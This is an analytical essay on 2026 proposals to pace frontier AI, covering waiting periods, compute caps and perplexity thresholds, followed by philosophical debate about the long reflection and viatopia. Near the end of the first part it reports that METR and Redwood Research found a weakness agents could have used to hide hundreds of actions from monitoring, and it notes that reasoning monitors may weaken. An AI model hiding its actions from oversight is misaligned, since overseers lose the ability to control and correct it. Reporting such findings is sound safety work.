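The US and Chinese governments were less receptive. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China and preserve an American monopoly.

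But both governments took smaller steps in late September, agreeing to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks on AI. Washington called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). A hotline may stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not limit what AI systems either country can build.

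On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignores it breaks no law. It resembles Amodei's first step but leaves out the agreed limits on the rate of progress that he wanted in the second.

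### A speed limit on self-improvement

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined five principles for a law on frontier AI. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that the law would apply only to frontier companies.

The first principle would require companies to assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally or selling it. Under the second, government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and regulators could block training, internal use or release. The third would make embedded evaluators compulsory. The fourth would impose a waiting period, and the fifth would stop companies from passing certain levels of capability until their safeguards had improved to match.

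Amodei wants the waiting period to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which one model builds the next without human involvement. He does not want to ban companies from using AI to speed up parts of their research, as they have for years. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help improve future frontier models, and an agency could extend the wait. Safety work would be exempt. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a news article reposted by Freedom Bunker, reports that he compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

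Researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait, so they would lose less time than the rule suggests:

time lost = length of wait × (1 − research speed with the old model ÷ research speed with the new one)

If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 90-day wait delays research by 45 days. If it makes research ten times faster, the delay is 81 days. The rule therefore goes from mild to strict as AI does more of the work. It also limits how often one model can help build the next, to about four times a year with a 90-day wait and up to 26 times with a 14-day wait.

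The definition of "significantly greater capabilities" will matter, because a company could try to avoid the wait by training a series of models that are each only slightly better than the last. The exemption for safety work could also become a loophole, because research that makes a model more reliable often makes it more useful.

Amodei announced that Anthropic would experiment with a 14-day wait. The company also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while smaller research projects continued. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), it had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Anthropic also postponed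 the general release of some advanced models and restricted internal use of one.

### Counting chips

The AI Futures Project prefers to limit what companies do with their computers. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job on its chips and sort them into jobs that could make AI more capable and jobs that could not. The company would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them. A cap would then limit the share of compute used for capabilities research.

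Larsen and Dean's example company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research, 19% on serving customers and 4% on other research, including safety. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.

A simplified calculation, which is not their own model, shows where a delay of that size could come from. Cutting the share from 64% to 15% leaves the company with less than a quarter of its former research compute. Its total compute must grow about 4.3-fold before 15% of the new total equals 64% of the old one. That takes

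log₂(64 ÷ 15) ≈ 2.1 doublings

In his model of a pause, the economist Li Gan assumed that compute doubles every six months. At that rate, the company needs about 12.6 months to return to where it was, and then follows its old path about a year late. If compute doubled only once a year, the delay would be about 25 months. Research completed before the cap still counts, which shortens the delay, but it would be longer if algorithms improved more slowly.

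The cap has a commercial advantage over a pause because the chips stay in use. In Larsen and Dean's example, lowering the company's capabilities share to about 20% raises the share that serves paying customers to 51%. The company gives up some future progress but can earn more now. The weak point is deciding which jobs count as capabilities research, which Larsen and Dean admit they cannot define precisely. They would count any job that improves capabilities, even if it also helps safety. They also think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they say governments should use it to prepare Plan A or a complete shutdown.

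In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, had already suggested four options for American law:

1. The government temporarily bans any improvement of frontier models, for example by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers.
2. Companies spend at least 70%, say, of their compute on customers and 25% on safety research whose code and results they publish. That leaves 5% for everything else.
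3. Companies may use a model for AI research only if they finished training it perhaps nine months earlier.
4. Independent assessors estimate each company's risk, and the government sets a maximum.

The publication rule in the second option is clever because auditors do not have to decide what counts as safety research. A company has little reason to disguise valuable capabilities work as safety research if its competitors can read it. Lifland and colleagues consider the fourth option ideal, but their example of a limit, 1% existential risk per month, is less strict than it sounds, because it would allow a risk of 11% over a year.

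### Measuring ability

Amodei would rather set capability thresholds than cap compute. Unlike a compute cap, a capability threshold does not weaken as algorithms improve. But capabilities are much harder to measure than chips are to count. Amodei does not propose specific thresholds and would leave that choice to a qualified agency.

OpenAI has suggested a yardstick. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token, or fragment of text. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then

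log-perplexity = average of −ln *p*

A lower score is better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 37% scores 0.99, and one that always gives it 50% scores 0.69. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists what OpenAI's models could do at different scores.

| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 converses fluently |
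| About 0.91 | GPT-4 reasons usefully in steps |
| Below 0.8 | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further abilities that OpenAI cannot predict |

Pachocki wants companies to agree on a limit that nobody crosses until they have better ways to monitor AI. Researchers now look for signs of bad behaviour in the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, but he expects current monitoring methods to become less effective.

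Exame describes two weaknesses in the measure. OpenAI's scores come from a fixed sample of its own internal code, so other companies cannot directly compare their models with OpenAI's. Much of a model's ability also comes from later training, which does not change its pretraining score. Pachocki himself recommends using several measures. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the measure as a good candidate. He quotes a METR employee who thinks it is much better than compute alone, because efficiency gains explain much of the recent acceleration.

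The table also shows why any threshold would be hard to choose. Pachocki says it was not obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, so a regulator would have to set the limit before knowing what models above it could do.

### Proposals and results

By the beginning of December, the companies had done far less than their leaders and critics had proposed.

| Lever | Proposal | What had happened |
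|---|---|---|
| Wait before a model helps to build its successor | 60 to 90 days (Amodei) or about nine months (Lifland and colleagues) | 14 days at Anthropic, as an experiment |
| Limit on research compute | 15% cap with audits (Larsen and Dean) | Still a proposal |
| Embedded evaluators | Compulsory at every frontier company | Anthropic has begun, and OpenAI promised to follow |
| Power to block a dangerous model | A regulator with legal authority | A voluntary accord |
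| Limit on capability | Thresholds that no company may cross without better safeguards | Still a proposal |
| Coordination with China | Verified limits on both sides | A hotline and talks |

Many critics think even the proposals are too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when he ought to stop. He supposes that Anthropic is six generations of models away from losing control, so six waits of 14 days would add 84 days. This calculation is generous to Anthropic, since it assumes that research stops during each wait. Under the legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, the total would be 12 to 18 months.

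Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI argues that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the strategy behind the plan. Amodei wants Anthropic to lead the field so that competitors copy its safety practices, but a leading company also makes its competitors hurry. Mowshowitz considers those practices inadequate, so he thinks spreading them does not justify speeding up competitors.

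Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first and people would lose its benefits. The concern about authoritarian states is a stronger argument against an American halt than against a verified international one, which would also bind China.

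### Who would write the rules

Other critics fear that the rules would serve Anthropic. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a conservative opinion piece in Hot Air, argues that the likely auditors belong to a small movement with financial and personal ties to the company, which had just sold shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, says that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but doesn't discuss the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects companies that can afford many lawyers to write the rules and keep others out.

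Amodei's design addresses part of this. Smaller companies would be exempt, states could pass stricter laws, and a company that obeyed the rules would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. These features would make the law a poor way to protect Anthropic from small competitors, although a company approaching the frontier would suddenly face heavy costs. To make the evaluators independent, the law would also need rules on who pays them and who can dismiss them.

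Capture could also make the law too lenient. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think nobody can yet reliably predict a model's dangers, so companies might be able to continue dangerous work with an official "stamp of approval". Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but does not expect Anthropic to fight for them. According to Common Dreams, he says the only federal bill its lobbyists have supported was an industry draft in October that would have overridden some state laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei says passing his five principles will be one of his top priorities. As an easy test, Bullock has proposed writing the bill that the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

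### China and the American government

Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up 12% to 23% of a lead that size. A one-year delay under a compute cap could use up all of it if Chinese companies continued at full speed.

Lifland and colleagues expect an American slowdown to slow China too, because Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones and could steal any better algorithms American companies develop. If half of China's progress depended on American work, a one-year American delay might shorten the American lead by six months instead of twelve. Nobody has measured that share well, and it would probably shrink as Chinese researchers learned to work without American models. Amodei would protect the lead with stricter controls on chip exports and on China's remote use of foreign data centres.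 These controls could slow Chinese companies, but they also support the Global Times's complaint and may make the third step of his plan harder.

The Trump administration's refusal is a more immediate obstacle than China. Lifland and colleagues think the government could, with almost no preparation, require American companies to pace their work, so it lacks only the political will. States could act on their own, which is one reason Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. But no state can negotiate limits with China.

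### Slowing down alone

Competition did not prevent all restraint. OpenAI stopped work on its best models twice, and Anthropic postponed a model within weeks of selling its shares. But OpenAI's pauses followed accidents, and a business-as-usual scenario already includes such reactions. Anthropic's delay is closer to a deliberate strategy, because Amodei says no incident prompted it.

OpenAI and Anthropic both complain that restraint puts them at a disadvantage when others do not share it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, says that the September pause was a real competitive disadvantage and that the company makes safety decisions without knowing what standards its competitors follow. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and Anthropic itself announced two improved models on 9 November.

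A company that pauses alone can delay the frontier only by the length of its lead. If it is one month ahead and pauses for six weeks, it delays the frontier by one month, because a competitor then takes over. Amodei is therefore right that a long unilateral pause would achieve little directly. Häggström answers that a company that may be about to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors do. He supports a position called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", which Scott Alexander opposes and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin have defended. Its supporters hope that a dramatic stop would change what governments and the public demand, and the six-week delay is too small to test that.

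Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much restraint there has been. Anthropic measures its delay against a private schedule, so nobody else can say whether it would otherwise have begun pretraining in November. The company's own account is also the source for the 14-day wait and for the more than 18,000 internal security problems it says it has found and fixed. Embedded evaluators could check such claims, and an early review of OpenAI suggests they would be useful. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the two organisations had not verified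 the repairs when OpenAI announced it had resumed training.

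## What a transition should lead to: existential security, the long reflection and viatopia

The pauses and waiting periods that people proposed for AI in 2026 would provide more time, but society would still have to decide how to use it. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks civilisation should first make itself safe and then work out what is worth pursuing. Another philosopher, William MacAskill, wants a society that is well placed to reach a very good future but hasn't yet chosen one. Karl Popper distrusted any overall aim and favoured correcting known evils one by one.

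### Safety before philosophy

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposes a strategy in three phases. Humanity reaches existential security, holds a "long reflection" on which future would be best, and only then sets out to achieve it. *What is existential security*, which quotes the book, explains that the first phase requires both dealing with immediate dangers and setting up lasting safeguards. Ord compares this to fighting the latest fire and also making sure that fire never threatens everything again.

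As with the hazard in Aschenbrenner's growth model, a low risk is not enough if it stays constant. At 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, which Ord puts at 5% of the time it has already survived. If each century's risk is a tenth lower than the last, the chance of surviving every century is

(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 90.5%

A civilisation could also have existential security if its risk of existential catastrophe stayed constant but tiny. A risk of one in 100 trillion per year adds up to only about 1% over a trillion years.

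Ord puts safety first because survivors can still correct their other mistakes. *The Long Reflection*, an excerpt from *The Precipice* (Ord 2020), argues that people can end the remaining injustices, including those inflicted on farm animals, if they survive. Ord does not think they can simply back away from the precipice, which he described to the Los Angeles Review of Books as a dangerous stretch of the journey rather than a cliff.

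Reflection comes before action because some actions are almost as final as extinction. MacAskill points out that Aristotle, a brilliant and morally serious man, defended slavery. *For A Deep Reflection*, a 2026 defence of the idea, argues that if people had settled the galaxy a few centuries ago, they might have taken slavery with them. Ord guesses that the reflection should last for centuries or more, while ordinary life and most kinds of progress continue. He accepts that a few ethical questions may be too urgent to leave until civilisation is safe.

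The researcher Lukas Gloor doubts that survival preserves as many options as this suggests. In an article quoted by MichaelA (2020) in *Quotes about the long reflection*, he argues that if careful, compassionate people end up in control, they will avert most bad futures. He sees a greater danger in civilisation surviving without such people ever gaining control. This is a good objection to caring only about extinction. It has less force against Ord, who also counts a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe. But it means that his first phase has to settle who holds power as well as whether humanity survives.

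Ord's *What kind of institution is needed for existential security?* (2022), written for a United Nations report, describes the institution he has in mind. It would need first-rate forecasters and the trust of both the public and elites in many countries. It would have to coordinate governments even when the burdens fell unevenly, and keep their support for generations. He compares the task to writing a constitution for humanity. But he would limit it to the few binding rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone, because a single world government might become totalitarian or make bad values permanent.

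Ord hopes that a new crisis could make such an institution acceptable, as the Second World War did for the United Nations. But the great powers kept their vetoes in 1945, and a year later the Soviet Union would not give up its veto even to control the atomic bomb. In *To face down existential risks like climate change and nuclear war*, a website that reposted his text objects that trust has to grow from local communities. By contrast, *The Time of Perils* (2025) argues that several leading theories of international relations predict a world system of governance if humanity survives. Even if that is right, the system could arrive too late for the dangers of the next few decades.

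### Viatopia

MacAskill used to promote the long reflection with Ord, but he now treats it as one version of a broader idea. His essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, January 2026) defines a viatopia as an intermediate state from which society is likely to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows which. He compares it to the education of a teenager who may not know what she wants to do with her life but can know that schooling will keep her options open.

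Some of the features MacAskill lists are useful whatever people want, like the "primary goods" that the philosopher John Rawls thought every rational person would want. They are material abundance, scientific knowledge and technology, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, gains from trade, and very low catastrophic risk. Other features help a society choose its direction. Such a society keeps many futures possible, encourages people to reflect on their values, and arranges public debate so that better arguments win. Its decisions help people achieve what they value, and it is stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. MacAskill calls the list provisional.

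The notes to the newsletter version, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, define viatopia more strictly. Its expected value must be at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go from here. If the best feasible outcome scores 100 and extinction scores 0, a viatopia must have an expected score of at least 50.

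| Society | Possible futures | Expected value | Viatopia? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe but complacent | Certain to score 30 | 30 | No |
| Well placed | 70% chance of 90, 30% chance of 10 | 66 | Yes |
| Reckless | 55% chance of 100, 45% chance of extinction | 55 | Yes |

The first row shows why MacAskill wants more than existential security. The last row shows that a society with a 45% chance of extinction could qualify on the number alone. His list of features excludes that society. So does his alternative definition for people who doubt that value can be measured, which requires a very high probability of a near-best outcome. The features are a better guide than the number because nobody knows how to score the best feasible future.

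MacAskill argues against aiming at a fixed utopia because people since Plato have described perfect societies that later generations found repellent, and our own visions will probably do no better. He also rejects solving the most urgent problems one at a time, because a society facing superintelligence would have many huge problems at once and would have to rank them. It might, for example, have to choose between speeding AI up to cure diseases and slowing it down to gain wisdom and security. He fears that without a larger aim it would sacrifice the long term for quick gains.

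### Piecemeal reform

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, written during the Second World War, Popper defended the approach that MacAskill rejects. He wanted reformers to look for and fight their society's greatest and most urgent evils instead of pursuing its greatest ultimate good. He called this piecemeal social engineering. It could be ambitious, but each reform had to be limited enough that people could see what it did and repair the damage if it failed.

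His reasons were partly about knowledge. A government that changes one institution can compare the results with what it expected, but a government that rebuilds a whole society can't tell which change caused which effect. China's communes later showed how deadly this can be. Rebuilding a society also takes so long that the next generation may want a different ideal, in which case people have made their sacrifices for nothing.

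He also had political reasons. People who disagree about the ideal society can often agree that hunger or torture is wrong. No scientific method can settle a dispute between two ideals, so a government committed to one of them is tempted to suppress supporters of the other. The government will also hear many complaints during the upheaval, and if it dismisses them as an unavoidable part of progress, it loses the information it needs to correct its mistakes.

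Later writers added to the case. The political scientist Charles Lindblom observed in 1959 that officials can often agree on a policy without agreeing on its purpose. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people can see that one arrangement is less unjust than another without knowing what perfect justice is, just as they can compare the heights of two other mountains without knowing about Everest. The futurist Kevin Kelly calls gradual improvement "protopia".

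A piecemeal reformer can therefore answer MacAskill's point about priorities by starting with whatever threatens the most harm. War and engineered pandemics would be near the top of that list, as they would in a viatopia. Piecemeal reform is weaker where a mistake leaves nobody to learn from it, an objection Ord rightly makes to trial and error in general. This objection justifies looking ahead for fatal mistakes, but does not by itself justify aiming for a near-best future.

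### A claim on the asteroids

Suppose a company wants to send mining machines to the asteroids and own whatever they reach. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming celestial bodies, but since 2015 US law has let citizens own the materials they extract. The three approaches would lead to roughly the following outcomes for this company.

| Approach | Permit | Forbid | Postpone |
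|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's three phases | Mining on a scale that people could reverse | Anything that could threaten Earth | Permanent ownership on a vast scale, and settling other stars |
| Viatopia | Claims that add to wealth and leave room for others | A claim that would let one owner dominate | The final division of space |
| Piecemeal reform | A few temporary licences, with regular reviews | Practices already known to cause harm | Wider licences, until the first results are in |

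The piecemeal answer could come too late, even though it looks the most sensible while the company is small. Suppose the company's machines can copy themselves, so that its holdings double every year, starting from one asteroid out of about a million worth having. After ten years it owns about 0.1% of them, after 17 years an eighth, and after 20 years all of them. A regulator who waits for visible harm might begin to worry only in the last few years, when the company could already be too powerful to restrain. A cap in the first licence would prevent this, but only if somebody had thought about the total in advance.

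Settling other stars is a clearer case, because nobody could reliably recall a self-copying probe once it had left at close to the speed of light. A reformer who wants reversible steps should therefore also refuse permission to launch one. The approaches differ most over projects that are reversible now but might later become irreversible.

In a 2018 interview, MacAskill considered another solution, dividing the universe equally among the ten billion people who might be alive and letting them trade. By his rough estimate, each would get about 1,000 galaxies. He expected a fairly good result, but worried that many owners might miss a moral truth that longer reflection would have revealed. Dividing the universe equally at the start would also permanently fix one answer to the question that the reflection is supposed to study.

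### The power to make everyone wait

The economist Robin Hanson attacks the long reflection in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He argues that many irreversible changes come from ordinary choices that add up over a few decades. If parents in one region each decide to raise their children in a more widely spoken language, the local language dies without anyone having decided to abolish it. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only had to prevent nuclear war.

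Supporters reply that they want to postpone much less than this. Ord would delay only bold steps that could lock in a large part of humanity's future, and *For A Deep Reflection* accepts that nobody could freeze progress for 1,000 years. Enforcing this narrower delay would take less power, particularly for launches to other stars, which would be rare and probably easy to detect. But Ord also mentions redesigning human biology as a step people might take too early. Delaying that would mean monitoring clinics in every country, which comes close to the preventive policing that Bostrom considered.

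Hanson's second objection is that the long reflection could become locked in. People who grew up in a society devoted to discussing values would come to see it as normal, perhaps ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. Hanson quotes Felix Stocker, who asks in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* why people who had managed 10,000 years of collective philosophy would ever want to stop.

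Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in a paper on AGI and lock-in that MacAskill cites, argue that an institution could pursue its agenda for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and let it defend itself. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls it utopian to expect the great powers to agree to this. If that doubt is justified, such lock-in is less likely, but so is the long reflection, which may need a similar agreement because nobody could make everyone wait without close cooperation between the great powers. An institution created through such cooperation might also outlast any reason for having it.

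AI might shorten the long reflection. *For A Deep Reflection* suggests that AI-assisted thinking could achieve more in a few years than people could in 1,000, and MacAskill now also thinks that reflection may not need to last long. A five-year delay would require less enforcement than a longer one and give people less time to grow attached to it. But relying on AI would give great influence to whoever trained the systems. In 2018 MacAskill called it reckless to tell an AI to work out what is right and then do it. He wanted AI to supply arguments while people made the judgements, perhaps handing over some decisions gradually.

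A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* worries about long chains of reasoning that nobody checks against experience, because each step can introduce an error. The reader would therefore have people expand into space while they reflect, so that they can test their reasoning. Popper would have sympathised with the demand for experiments, but people could run many of them on Earth, where they can still change their minds.

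### Consent and the cost of delay

Readers of MacAskill's essay on Forethought's newsletter doubt that the public would slow down for this. One objects to the word "we", arguing that most people are unwilling or unable to hold such a discussion and that even the willing can't agree. Arel (2025), in *Viatopia and Buy-In*, accepts that the idea is far outside what most people would now consider. But he is optimistic, because he thinks most people are content once their main needs are met, and a rich society could meet those needs while restricting only the most dangerous technologies. He also expects help from AI companies, because most of their leaders have signed principles about careful planning. Those signatures are weak evidence, since they date from 2017 and the companies have raced each other ever since, as Arel partly acknowledges.

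People can also be content without having consented. Those who live well may not protest when somebody else decides which futures stay open, but MacAskill's viatopia requires people to take part in that decision.

People would also die waiting for the long reflection to end. MacAskill once compared 10,000 years of reflection to the few minutes, at least, that a person should spend on choosing a career. If civilisation lasts another billion years, 10,000 years is the same fraction of that time as about seven hours is of an 80-year life. The delay may look trivial for civilisation, but it would last 125 consecutive lifetimes, and the people living through it would bear the burden.

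The harm from delay depends on what has to wait. Postponing the settlement of distant galaxies would do almost no harm to people now alive. But about 60 million people die each year, so delaying a cure for ageing and disease by ten years could result in up to 600 million deaths. Ord would let most progress continue, but a cure for ageing might also be hard to reverse, for instance if it allowed dictators to rule for centuries. A society could deal with that danger by limiting terms of office, which would be far less cruel than withholding the cure.

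### Who decides that it is over

If ending an intermediate condition required everyone's agreement, it would probably continue indefinitely. If the world had 100 political blocs and each independently had a 95% chance of wanting to end it, the chance that all would agree would be 0.6%. A simple majority would be easier to reach, but it could take an irreversible step that almost half the world opposed.

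In *The Precipice*, Ord suggests a compromise in which humanity would preserve its options by delaying choices that close off many others, or by requiring a large supermajority for them. Even the commitment to avoid extinction could be overturned, though only with great difficulty, like a constitution. He would also let people take each major step once they were confident enough about it, so the reflection would not need a single end date.

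Constitutions can protect injustices, as the American one did by forbidding any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves. Because that protection had an expiry date, Congress was able to ban the trade from the first day of 1808. A steering institution's powers could similarly lapse unless its members renewed them. This would reverse the effect of Hanson's veto, because a small group could end the delay but not prolong it.

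The philosopher Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose proposal Arel describes, would have people keep making careful decisions at every stage, with no final reflection. This avoids the question of when the reflection ends, but people would still need a rule for each irreversible decision.

MacAskill's list contains the same difficulty, since he wants a society that keeps its options open and is also hard to overturn. A society can do both only if its procedure for making decisions is stable while its conclusions can change, and if the procedure includes a way to remove the people who run it. Popper thought that institutions that let people dismiss bad rulers without bloodshed were more important than choosing the right rulers.

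Expiry dates are also risky, because if the power to postpone a step lapses while governments are quarrelling over it, anyone is free to take that step. The rules could therefore depend on what is at stake. A limit on asteroid claims could safely expire as long as any new claims were temporary, but a ban on sending self-copying probes to other stars should stay in force until a large majority votes to lift it.
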